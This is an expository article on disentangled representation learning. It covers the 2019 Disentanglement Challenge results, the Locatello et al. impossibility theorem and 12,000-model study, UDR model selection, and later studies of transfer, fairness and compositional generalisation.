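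The table gives six of the eleven entries on AIcrowd's final stage 2 leaderboard, with the sum of ranks calculated from the scores.

| Place | FactorVAE | DCI | SAP | IRS | MIG | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.164 | 0.570 | 0.392 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.893 | 0.589 | 0.192 | 0.447 | 0.268 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.621 | 0.348 | 0.161 | 0.609 | 0.250 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.523 | 0.404 | 0.159 | 0.642 | 0.237 | 21 |
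| 8 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.043 | 0.805 | 0.008 | 40 |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.012 | 0.664 | 0.013 | 45 |

It is less clear who won. *Disentanglement Challenge* (2019) claims first place for the existing FactorVAE method with a larger network and longer training, but its stage 2 scores match no row of the leaderboard. Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *Variational Learning with Disentanglement-PyTorch*, reported third place in both stages. Their stage 2 scores are in the fourth row, but a team above them may have been ineligible or disqualified. They used β-TCVAE, pretrained on the simple renderings because the competition allowed only eight hours of training. When they varied their model's 20 latents one at a time, only seven changed the picture. MPI3D also has seven factors, but some of the seven latents still controlled several features.

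IRS was an obvious weakness in the scoring. In stage 2, the entries that finished eighth and last had the two best IRS scores, and the runner-up had the worst. AIcrowd's list of submissions shows that the last-placed entry was a version of the organisers' starter kit, submitted from an AIcrowd organiser's account. Another submission in AIcrowd's records scored 0.99998 on IRS and zero on both MIG and SAP. Seitzer noticed that IRS can stay high when training collapses and the latents carry almost no information, probably because a latent that hardly responds to anything also hardly responds to the wrong factors. Without IRS, the same entry would have won stage 2, but the top two totals would have been 6 and 7 instead of 12 and 18.

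The scores also disagreed with what entrants saw in their models. *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics* (Abdi et al., 2019) compared six methods on the simple renderings. β-TCVAE had the highest combined score and DIP-VAE-II the lowest, yet DIP-VAE-II had some of the more promising traversals. The FactorVAE method came last on the FactorVAE score. None of the six produced a truly disentangled representation, and Abdi's team judged all five metrics inadequate. The team had searched few settings, so the order of the methods means little, but that is a weaker reason to doubt the mismatch between scores and traversals.

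### What winning proved

These three teams all used existing disentanglement objectives (β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, all published by 2018) and improved the input, the starting weights, the size of the network or the length of training. Seitzer described the pretrained features as a strong inductive bias for natural images, but those features came from a network trained on human labels. The stage 2 entry went further and trained its network on simulation labels for the seven factors before giving it any photographs. Its success shows that labels from a simulation can help on real images, which was one of the competition's aims, but it is not evidence that a method can find the factors without labels.

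The ranking also involved some selection with labels. Teams could submit many times (the fourth-placed entry had 25 submissions), and Seitzer and colleagues explain that each leaderboard lists only a team's best result on that dataset. The hidden labels therefore determined which attempt was listed, and someone using the same method on unlabelled photographs would have no way to pick it.

An entry could also rank highly without disentangling the factors well. The top entry's MIG was 0.392, which means that, on average across factors, the gap in mutual information between the best latent and the next best was less than 40 per cent of the factor's entropy. Even the best entries were still some way from the clean separation that the word "disentangled" suggests.

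The organisers presented the results at NeurIPS that December. In 2025, different organisers ran a competition with a similar aim, though not a direct sequel, alongside a workshop at ICCV, a computer-vision conference. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)* that the field had largely remained confined to synthetic datasets. They describe only one workshop paper as using the competition's data. That paper, on editing images with text prompts, measured how well the edited image fitted the prompt and how good it looked, but did not compare latents with a list of factors.

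### For and against toy benchmarks

The best argument for datasets like dSprites is that their factors are known exactly, so anyone can easily check whether a latent represents one factor or mixes several. With photographs of a street, two people can disagree about whether a latent that changes both the light and the number of cars represents one factor or mixes two. Researchers can also change one assumption at a time, for example by removing some combinations of factors, and see which methods stop working.

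MPI3D let researchers test the effect of realism. Seitzer's stage 1 method did only slightly worse on photographs than on realistic renderings, with its FactorVAE score falling from 0.848 to 0.792 and its MIG from 0.347 to 0.292. Abdi and colleagues' FactorVAE score was higher on photographs (0.523) than on realistic renderings (0.361), which they had not expected. At least for these methods, the look of real photographs was not the main obstacle.

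But those photographs are still a toy benchmark in most other ways. They show one object, a plain background and every combination of seven factors. In a street scene, the number of objects varies, some properties exist only when a particular object is present, and many properties occur together. A score on a complete grid of independent factors can't show how a method would perform on such scenes. Even a change of objects lowered Seitzer and colleagues' DCI score from 0.809 to 0.589, although part of the fall may be due to their use of labels for the original objects.

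Toy benchmarks are therefore much more useful for exposing failures than for showing that a method works. In dSprites, the factors are independent and every combination of them appears. Real data rarely meet these conditions, and a method that does well on dSprites may depend on them. If a method fails even under such favorable conditions, there is little reason to expect it to do better on photographs of a street.

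## The 2019 critique: an impossibility theorem and 12,000 trained models

Locatello and colleagues posted their paper in November 2018 and presented it in 2019 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They proved a theorem that no method can find the factors from unlabelled data alone without further assumptions. The theorem leaves open whether the assumptions built into existing methods are good enough in practice, so they also ran a large experiment comparing the leading methods on seven toy datasets.

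### The theorem

Let $z$ be a list of two or more factors that vary independently, so that its probability density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. The theorem concerns reversible functions $f$ that turn one list of factor values into another. Infinitely many of them satisfy both

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \ \text{ for all } u.$$

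The left condition means that changing any one factor changes every entry of $f(z)$, which Locatello and colleagues call complete entanglement. The right condition means that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$.

The proof is short when there are two factors and both are Gaussian. Suppose an arrow's size $z_1$ and horizontal position $z_2$ are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. Their joint density is

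$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance of the point $(z_1, z_2)$ from the origin. Now rotate the point by 45 degrees:

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

A rotation changes neither distances nor areas, so $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ have the same joint density as the original factors and are also independent standard Gaussians. But each depends on both factors, since all four partial derivatives are $1/\sqrt2$ or $-1/\sqrt2$. If the size rises from 1 to 2 while the position stays at 0, both new variables rise from 0.71 to 1.41. Any other angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees also works, which gives the infinite family.

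Two programs could draw the same arrows from different variables. The first picks a size and a position and draws the arrow. The second picks $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$, rotates them back by 45 degrees to get a size and a position, and draws the arrow from those. Each image has the same probability under both programs, so a learning method given only unlabelled images cannot determine which program made them, however many it is given. If the method returns size and position, it has found the first program's variables but mixtures of the second's.

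Size seems the natural variable to people, but that preference doesn't come from the images. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) gives a less artificial example. People usually think of colour as hue and saturation, while a screen mixes red, green and blue. Both are reasonable ways to split colour into factors, and a model that learns one counts as entangled when judged against the other.

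Rotation alone is not enough for other distributions. If size and position are uniform between 0 and 1, their possible values fill a square, and a square turned by 45 degrees no longer covers the same points. Locatello and colleagues handle this by converting the factors to Gaussians, mixing them, and converting back:

$$f(u) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\, h(g(u)))\big).$$

Here $g$ replaces each factor's value with the probability that the factor is at most that value, which makes every factor uniform between 0 and 1. The function $h$ then turns each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian. The matrix $A$ has no zero entries and is orthogonal, so it preserves distances as a rotation does. Then $h^{-1}$ and $g^{-1}$ restore the original distribution. Since $g$ and $h$ act on each factor separately, all the mixing comes from $A$, and by the chain rule each derivative of $f$ is an entry of $A$ multiplied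 by nonzero terms.

The same 45-degree rotation can mix two uniform factors if they are first converted to the Gaussian scale. A size of 0.84 and a position of 0.50 become roughly 1 and 0 on that scale. The rotation gives about 0.7 for both new variables, which converts back to 0.76 on the uniform scale. If the size then rises to 0.98 while the position stays at 0.50, both new variables rise to 0.93. The new variables are still independent and uniform, so a penalty on dependence between latents cannot detect the mixing.

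### What the theorem leaves open

Locatello and colleagues say that disentangling may still be possible in practice despite their result, because real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. They argue that the bias must lead the method to one of the many solutions that fit equally well, and that this solution must match the way the data arose. For example, a method that favours decoders that draw an arrow without first rotating the variables would succeed on images from the first program and fail on those from the second, although the images are the same.

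The theorem also has technical limits. It assumes independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes that the factors have a probability density, which excludes discrete factors such as shape in dSprites, but discrete factors have the same problem. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records the first result and whether the two results match. These records are independent and equally likely to take either value, just like the original tosses, but the second record depends on both coins. Finally, the theorem applies only to learners that see separate, unlabelled observations. Labels, or pairs of images known to share a factor, provide information that the distribution of single images lacks.

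### The 1999 precedent

Locatello and colleagues wrote that disentangling is impossible without inductive biases "(perhaps unsurprisingly)", and they pointed to earlier work on independent component analysis, or ICA. ICA recovers independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones in one room. When the mixing is linear, a classic result by Pierre Comon guarantees recovery if at most one source is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains that this condition is needed because two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. The 45-degree rotation is an example of this Gaussian case.

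Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that when the mixing can be nonlinear, infinitely many solutions produce independent components without additional structure, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) recounts. Those components may still be mixtures of the true sources, according to *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021). Locatello and colleagues claimed only one main novelty over this work, an explicit construction in which every new variable depends on every old one.

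The same 1999 paper also contained a positive result, which *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes as recovery of two sources, up to a rotation, when the mixing function is conformal (locally angle-preserving). Later researchers obtained more general guarantees by assuming that the sources are independent given an additional observed variable, such as a time index or class label. The 2022 paper does without this variable and instead restricts the mixing function by assuming a form of sparsity. So ICA researchers had long looked for the right extra assumptions, whereas most disentanglement papers before 2019 proposed a new penalty and left their assumptions implicit.

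β-VAE and its successors also used a standard Gaussian prior, for which even linear mixtures cause trouble. Duan and colleagues, who included several members of the β-VAE team, agreed that the impossibility was old news. What they found surprising was that disentangling VAEs seemed to work at all.

### The experiment

Locatello and colleagues trained models with six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE. For each method they chose six penalty strengths in advance (for β-VAE, β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16), and they ran every setting with 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. The paper reports "more than 12,000", and Google's blog post about the study, *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Bachem, 2019), gives 12,800. The extended journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning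 of Disentangled Representations*, adds photographs of a robot arm from the MPI3D dataset and reports over 14,000 models.

The researchers trained models on seven datasets. Four were existing datasets (dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D), and three were new variants of dSprites with randomly coloured shapes, a noisy background, or a background cut from Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. All models had the same convolutional network, ten latents, the same optimiser and 300,000 training steps, so differences in scores would come from the objective, the penalty strength or the seed rather than from a better network. The researchers scored each model on six metrics: BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG, DCI, SAP and Modularity.

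Repeating the study would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor. The team therefore released more than 10,000 of the trained models, along with disentanglement_lib, a library of the study's methods, metrics and test procedures. Other researchers could then test a new metric or selection rule on the same models, as Duan and colleagues soon did.

### Independent samples, correlated means

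Most of the methods try to make the latents independent of one another, and Locatello and colleagues first checked whether the methods succeed. For each model, they measured the total correlation of latents sampled from the encoder, which include its noise, and that of the encoder's means. A stronger penalty generally lowered the total correlation of the samples. But it raised the total correlation of the means, substantially for β-VAE and β-TCVAE and less for FactorVAE.

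The noise can explain such a gap. Suppose two latents each have a variance of 1, of which 0.99 is independent noise and 0.01 comes from the means. Even if the two means always agree, the samples have a correlation of only 0.01. The duplication would barely affect a penalty on the samples. But researchers normally use the means as the representation, and here one mean is a copy of the other. DIP-VAE-I avoided the problem because it penalises correlation between the means directly.

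### How much the method matters

Each new method had come with evidence that it disentangled better than β-VAE. In the study, the six methods' score ranges overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best across datasets and metrics. A good run with a poor penalty strength often beat a bad run with a good penalty strength.

To measure this, the team tried to predict each model's score from its method alone, using the average score of all models trained with that method. This explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores, averaged over datasets and metrics. Predicting from both the method and the penalty strength explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent was due to the random seed.

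Locatello and colleagues concluded that seeds and penalty strengths seem to matter more than the choice of method. Together they do, but the method still explained 37 per cent of the variance on average, more than the 22 points that penalty strength added. The method's share also varied widely. It explained 1 per cent of the variance in BetaVAE scores on Cars3D and 89 per cent on the *Scream* dataset, where AnnealedVAE performed poorly and may account for much of the difference between methods. On dSprites, the method explained 26 per cent of the variance in MIG, and adding the penalty strength raised this to 72 per cent.

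The team did not search for each method's best settings, so the study cannot show how the methods compare at their best. It also used batches of 64 images for every method, whereas the original papers used 400 for DIP-VAE and 2,048 for β-TCVAE. These choices weaken any ranking of the methods, but they matter less for the finding about seeds, because a reliable method should give similar results across runs with the same settings.

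### Choosing a model without labels

Users could deal with the variation between seeds by training, say, fifty models and keeping the best, but only if they could tell which was best. All six metrics need labels for the factors, so Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to choose models without labels. They tried quantities that any user can compute, including the reconstruction error, the divergence from the prior, and the total correlation. Some of these correlated with the disentanglement scores on some datasets, but there was no clear pattern.

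They then tested whether a user could find a good setting on a labelled dataset, such as dSprites, and reuse it elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they found the highest-scoring setting for a random seed, metric and dataset. They trained a model with that setting and another seed, and compared it with a randomly selected model. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model.

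| Where the chosen setting was tested | 2019 paper | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric, same dataset | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Different metric, same dataset | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Same metric, different dataset | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different metric, different dataset | 54.9% | 52.7% |

A coin toss would give about 50 per cent. The high figure in the top row requires labels for the dataset of interest, which defeats the purpose. The bottom row is closest to real use, because a user with new data has neither labels nor a guarantee that the chosen metric captures what matters. Settings carried over well between dSprites and its coloured variant, but those datasets are nearly the same. Even with a good setting, the user could not tell good runs from bad ones.

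Scores drop when only the metric changes because the metrics rank models differently. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* compares two models trained on Shapes3D whose traversals look about equally good. The first scores higher on MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), but the second scores higher on DCI (0.94 versus 0.77).

### Learning from fewer examples

The 2012 argument for disentangling was partly that it would reduce the amount of labelled data needed for later tasks. Locatello and colleagues tested this with about the simplest task available, predicting the values of the factors from the representation. They trained two kinds of predictor, logistic regression and gradient boosted trees (a large set of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it). The training sets had 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples. Their measure of efficiency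 was

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{average accuracy with 100 examples}}{\text{average accuracy with 10,000 examples}}.$$

A predictor that reaches 60 per cent accuracy with 100 examples and 90 per cent with 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.67, the first accuracy divided by the second. If disentangled representations make learning easier, models with higher disentanglement scores should have efficiencies closer to 1. The researchers found no reliable relationship between disentanglement scores and efficiency.

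The ratio can be high even when a representation is poor. Suppose a representation contains so little information that accuracy is 30 per cent with 100 examples and 32 per cent with 10,000. Its efficiency is 0.94, much higher than in the previous example, although its accuracy is lower at both sample sizes. Something similar happened with AnnealedVAE on the *Scream* dataset, where some models had high efficiency because they performed badly however much data the predictor had.

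The results were also less negative than the headline finding suggests. On Shapes3D, higher DCI and MIG scores were associated with higher efficiency when the predictor was boosted trees. Most disentanglement scores correlated with accuracy itself on the dSprites variants and, to some degree, on Shapes3D, but the correlation was weaker or absent on other datasets such as Cars3D. Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether separating the factors had caused the higher accuracy or some metrics give higher scores to representations that contain more information.

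Locatello et al. did not find that disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed to learn downstream tasks, but they urged caution in interpreting this result. Most of their models were not well disentangled, so the experiment could reveal little about the value of representations that are. They also had not tested interpretability or fairness. More broadly, they knew of no earlier work that compellingly showed disentanglement to be useful, since where β-VAE had helped with other tasks, the benefit might have come from something else. The journal version softened this criticism after new experiments on fairness and visual reasoning.

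The researchers listed other limits of their study. It used only images, most of them synthetic, with a few independent factors. It also tried only one kind of network, and another architecture might have had a better inductive bias.

### Why VAEs often find the factors anyway

A month after the preprint appeared, *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) offered an explanation for the successes. Like Burgess and colleagues' account of β-VAE, it started from the noise that the encoder adds to each latent independently, but it derived a more precise consequence for the decoder. Near any given image, training pushes the decoder towards a state in which small changes to different latents alter the pixels in perpendicular directions. Principal components analysis (PCA) also finds perpendicular directions.

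As in Burgess and colleagues' account, a code that mixes position and size incurs a larger penalty than one that keeps them separate, because position needs more precision than size. This is consistent with the theorem. Both codes can produce the same distribution of images, but the VAE's objective also depends on the form of the encoder's noise, so it favors the separate code. This preference is an accidental inductive bias of the model, since nobody chose independent noise in order to separate factors.

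The bias leads to the right factors only if the factors affect the pixels by different amounts and in roughly perpendicular directions. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* by slightly altering each image in standard datasets. The alterations preserved the factors exactly but changed how much the images varied in different directions. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method not based on a VAE did as well as before.

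Their result fits the theorem closely. The VAE supplies a bias that happens to suit the usual benchmarks, and a mild change to the images is enough to remove the match. But the bias isn't strong enough to determine the outcome, since training runs in the 2019 study that differed only in their random seed often disagreed.

### Selecting models by agreement

Duan and colleagues used the disagreement between seeds to choose models without labels. They assumed that disentangled models of a dataset resemble one another, while entangled models are each entangled differently. Rolínek and colleagues had given them a reason to expect this, since a VAE that succeeds should find the same factors in each run, apart from their order and sign. A user can therefore look for models that agree with other runs.

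Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), trains models with several seeds for each setting and compares them in pairs. For each pair, it tabulates how strongly every latent in one model is related to every latent in the other. When two models match well, each active latent is strongly related to one latent in the other model and unrelated to the rest. A latent's score is the square of its strongest relation divided by the sum of all its relations. A latent with relations of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.81, while one with two relations of 0.6 scores 0.30. UDR averages these scores over the active latents in both models, and a model's final score is the median over its comparisons.

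Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models on three datasets, using the trained models from the 2019 study for dSprites and Shapes3D. They found an average rank correlation of 0.54 between UDR and four supervised metrics, or 0.60 when they also compared models across settings. UDR therefore agreed with the supervised metrics nearly as well as those metrics agreed with one another (an average correlation of 0.67). Five comparisons per model were enough for a reasonable ranking.

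This substantially answers the claim that good models "seemingly cannot be identified" without labels. On the same toy datasets, UDR was much more informative than the simple quantities Locatello and colleagues had tried. But with a correlation of 0.54 or 0.60, it still makes many mistakes, and Duan and colleagues described two systematic ones. UDR cannot find a single good model among many bad ones, because no other model has learned a similar representation. It also doesn't penalise a model for missing factors, and models that learn only some of them often score higher than models that learn them all.

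A more basic problem is that the runs could all learn the same wrong variables, since agreement between them shows only that training is reproducible. If a VAE's bias consistently favoured a mixture of the factors on some dataset, UDR would give high scores to entangled models, and a user without labels would have no warning. Duan and colleagues accept part of this point, since they count any valid way of splitting up the data as disentangled, even if it differs from the one the benchmark's designers chose. That is reasonable for colour, but less helpful to someone who needs one particular factor, such as a person's sex, in its own latent.

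The critics gave UDR only limited credit. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* says that it may help to select stable settings, but calls model selection without labels an unsolved problem. Locatello's doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), is slightly milder. It says that choosing models without labels "appears challenging in practice" and reserves the word "impossible" for the theorem. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) still describes the problem as open and proposes another method for it.

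## Tests of whether disentanglement helps with other tasks, 2019 to 2022

The 2019 critique did not find that disentanglement reliably reduced the number of labels needed, but most of its models were poorly disentangled and its test task was very simple. Over the next three years, several teams, many of which included Locatello, used harder tasks and better representations. DeepMind researchers had already claimed one large benefit in 2017, reporting that disentanglement helps an agent cope with changes in its surroundings.

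### DARLA and the claim about transfer

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its learned behaviour often fails when the surroundings look different, even if the task is the same. In *DARLA*, Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent this by training the agent's vision first. They trained a β-VAE to encode unlabelled frames, froze its encoder, and then trained the agent to choose actions from the latents.

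One test was a 3D game with a pink room and a green room. The agent gained a point for each can or balloon it collected and lost a point for each hat or cake. During training, cakes and balloons appeared in both rooms, but hats and cans appeared only in the green one. The test put hats and cans in the pink room. If a latent mixes object and room, the agent may learn that cans in the green room are good, which doesn't help it with a can in the pink room. With a separate latent for the object, the agent can ignore the room. In other tests, a robot arm reached for an object, either in a simulation with new colours and camera positions or in the real world.

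Higgins and colleagues reported a median improvement of 270.3 per cent in the changed surroundings, across tasks and three learning algorithms. In their conclusion they call this a "2.7 times improvement", so the agents may have scored 2.7 or 3.7 times as much. The same pipeline did much worse with an entangled β-VAE that had the same architecture and training images, which rules out extra data as the explanation.

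The comparison doesn't show that disentanglement caused the better transfer. The team made the entangled version by lowering β, from 175 to 1 for the robot arm and from 1 to 0.1 for the game, which also lets more information through. For the arm, the disentangled encoder used 8 of its 32 latents and the entangled one used all 32. An agent may transfer better simply because it receives less irrelevant detail.

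The team's other evidence was a correlation of 0.6 between the agents' scores in the pink room and a measure of disentanglement. To compute this measure, they trained linear classifiers to recognise the room and the object from the latents, using only some of the room–object pairs, and tested them on the remaining pairs. The agents faced nearly the same test. The correlation therefore shows that when a simple classifier can generalise from an encoder's latents, an agent usually can too, but it is weak evidence that separate latents are the reason.

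The β-VAE had also been trained on images of every object in both rooms before the agent began to learn. Only the part of the system that chose actions had not been trained on cans in the pink room. Later experiments showed how much this earlier exposure matters.

### Reasoning puzzles

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, compared far more representations. They made puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, a common kind of IQ test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of dSprites or Shapes3D images with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing image from six candidates. One to three factors stay constant along each row. The solver has to work out from the two complete rows which factors these are, and then apply the rule to the third.

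The team trained 360 VAEs without labels (six method variants, six penalty strengths, five seeds and two datasets), then trained ten reasoning networks on each VAE, or 3,600 reasoning networks in total. Up to 20,000 training steps, accuracy on the puzzles correlated strongly with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, slightly less with DCI, and only weakly with MIG and SAP. Reconstruction error predicted accuracy much less well during this period, which suggests that the benefit came from how the latents represented the information rather than how much they contained. By 100,000 steps, the correlation with disentanglement had mostly disappeared, and reconstruction error was the better predictor.

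van Steenkiste and colleagues concluded that disentangled representations need fewer examples. This is probably the best evidence for the 2012 argument, but "fewer" is relative. Each training step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 puzzles, whereas the original hope was to learn from a handful of labels. The puzzles also suit disentangled codes unusually well. Their rules, like the BetaVAE score, are about factors that stay the same. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the Shapes3D experiment with a different training method and again found a benefit only at small sample sizes.

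### Fairness

The second favourable study reused the 12,600 models from the 2019 critique. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, asked whether a prediction about one factor depends on another factor that should be irrelevant, such as a person's sex. They treated each pair of factors in turn as the target and the sensitive factor. For each model and target they trained boosted trees on 10,000 labelled examples, which gave more than 90,000 predictors. Their measure was

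$$\text{unfairness}(\hat y) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} TV\big(p(\hat y),\, p(\hat y \mid s)\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction, $s$ runs over the $|S|$ values of the sensitive factor, and $TV$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose a predictor calls half of all arrows large, but 60 per cent of those on the left and 40 per cent of those on the right. Each side differs from the overall rate by 10 points, so the unfairness is 0.10.

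The target and sensitive factors were always independent, but predictions could still be unfair. Both factors affect the same pixels, so a predictor can confuse them. On five of the seven datasets the distance reached 15 to 25 per cent. Higher scores on every disentanglement metric except Modularity consistently correlated with lower unfairness, and the correlation was strongest for DCI.

Accuracy may explain part of this result. A perfect predictor is fair if the factor it predicts is independent of the sensitive one, and the more disentangled models also gave more accurate predictors. The team therefore compared each model with the five closest to it in accuracy, subtracting their average disentanglement and unfairness scores from its own. Models that were more disentangled than others of similar accuracy still tended to be fairer. But the correlations were weaker, and they did not hold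 for the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D or for four of the six scores on SmallNORB.

Disentanglement is probably related to fairness even after accounting for accuracy, at least with boosted trees. A tree splits on one latent at a time, so it can easily ignore a sensitive factor that has its own latent. Other predictors might benefit less. The sensitive factors in these experiments were also properties such as wall colour. In a bank's records, sex may be correlated with income, so a predictor that ignores the latent for sex can still treat men and women differently. Users may not need a disentanglement score to get a fairer predictor. When Locatello and colleagues chose the most accurate predictor, it was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2 per cent of the time.

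### A square on the right

Disentanglement was also supposed to help models handle new combinations of familiar factors. Someone who has seen squares on the left of a screen, and hearts on both sides, can easily recognise a square on the right. A model with separate latents for shape and position should be able to do the same.

Suppose a researcher removes from dSprites every image with a square in the right half. This removes 122,880 images and leaves 614,400, which still include every shape and every position. A VAE trained on the remaining images might learn one latent for shape and another for horizontal position. If the encoder then receives a square on the right, it should give the shape latent its usual value for squares and the position latent its usual value for that position. The decoder should turn those values into a square on the right.

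Training doesn't guarantee that a model can encode or decode an image of a square on the right if the training images didn't include one. The encoder might return the code of a similar training image, such as an ellipse on the right, and the decoder wasn't trained on the code for a square on the right. The model could still get a perfect disentanglement score on the training images, because each latent does track one factor in those images.

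The missing images also make shape and position slightly dependent, with a mutual information of about 0.12 nats, so FactorVAE and β-TCVAE slightly penalize the correct code.

Montero and colleagues studied this kind of generalisation in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), using three classes of VAE and synthetic images. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) reports that they found disentanglement did not improve generalisation, and that they considered it necessary but not sufficient. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes their results similarly. It also criticises tests that withhold only one corner of the possible combinations, because a withheld image can match a training image in every relevant factor but one. For example, for each withheld square, the training set contains a heart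 of the same size in the same place. But this overlap should make the test easier, so failing it is more serious.

A larger study reached a similar conclusion. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained over 2,000 models with 17 approaches, including β-VAE, three methods with weak supervision, ordinary networks trained on factor labels, and networks pretrained on large collections of photographs. They then tested how well the models predicted the factors in images unlike those they had trained on. In one test, the training images showed small hearts and large squares, and the test images showed small squares and large hearts. Other tests withheld values in the middle or at the end of a factor's range during training.

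All of the models struggled when a factor took a value outside its training range. They tended to predict a value inside the range, such as medium size for a large object. Their predictions for the other factors stayed fairly accurate if only one factor was unfamiliar, so the models kept the factors apart to some extent. Results were worse on more realistic images. Even the supervised networks failed, though they had the labels that unsupervised disentanglement does without, so a method that found the right factors in the training images could still fail in the same way.

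Some experiments were more encouraging. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) describes a model that could reconstruct handwritten digits with combinations of digit and stroke thickness left out of its training data, such as a thick 7. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), models trained on data with correlated factors could encode and generate unfamiliar combinations, such as the smallest object seen from the most extreme angle. These models did so even though their latents for the two correlated factors were entangled, which counts against Montero and colleagues' view that disentanglement is necessary for such generalisation.

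Part of the disagreement may come from which factors the researchers combined. Factors interact when one factor's effect on the image depends on another. For example, rotation changes a square's outline differently from a heart's. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), Montero and colleagues showed in 2024 that highly disentangled models can still fail when factors interact. The 2025 and 2026 papers both describe the relation between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation as unsettled.

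### New colours and real photographs

In the example of the square, the input is new to the encoder itself, whereas in DARLA's game it was new only to the agent. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested these two cases separately in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*.

The team used images of a robot finger with three joints beside a cube. The seven factors are the joint angles and the cube's colour, rotation and two position coordinates. The finger often hides part of the cube. It also can't pass through the cube, so some combinations of factors are impossible and the factors are correlated. The team made a million simulated images and took 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half on single images and half on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, which is a form of weak supervision. The network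 from the 2019 critique could not capture all seven factors, so they built a much deeper one. Only the models trained on pairs became highly disentangled, and 29 per cent of those scored above 0.99 on DCI.

In the first case, the encoder had seen cubes of eight colours, but the predictor that used its latents had trained on only some of those colours, such as red. Suppose an entangled encoder stores position plus colour in one latent and position minus colour in another, where red has the value zero. For red cubes both latents equal the position, so a predictor can learn to use only the first. If it receives a cube with colour 0.5, its answer is wrong by 0.5. If position and colour had separate latents, the change of colour would not affect the position latent.

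The experiments supported this reasoning, with more disentangled models giving lower errors on the unfamiliar colours. The correlation was strong for boosted trees but mild for neural networks, which seemed to benefit only when disentanglement was very high. Dittadi and colleagues had expected this difference, since neural networks can do more of the disentangling themselves.

In the second case, the colours were new to the encoder as well, and the correlation was weaker. On photographs of the real robot, the correlation was "minor at best". Adding noise to the training images helped much more, and the predictors then located the cube in photographs with an average error below 5 per cent along each axis.

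In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2021), Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues repeated the comparison with agents on the same robot. They trained 240 VAEs, then 11,520 policies (the networks that choose an agent's actions) to reach for the cube or push it to a target. On the reaching task, disentanglement was weakly correlated with reward when the colours were new only to the agent, and uncorrelated when they were new to the encoder too. The weak correlation disappeared after they adjusted for how accurately a small network could predict the factors from the latents, so a more disentangled representation was no better for the agent than an equally informative one.

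An agent might not benefit from disentanglement because its network mixes all the latents in the first layer. Träuble and colleagues therefore trained half of the policies with a penalty that encourages this layer to use few latents. These policies generalised better overall, but there was still no clear link between disentanglement and generalisation.

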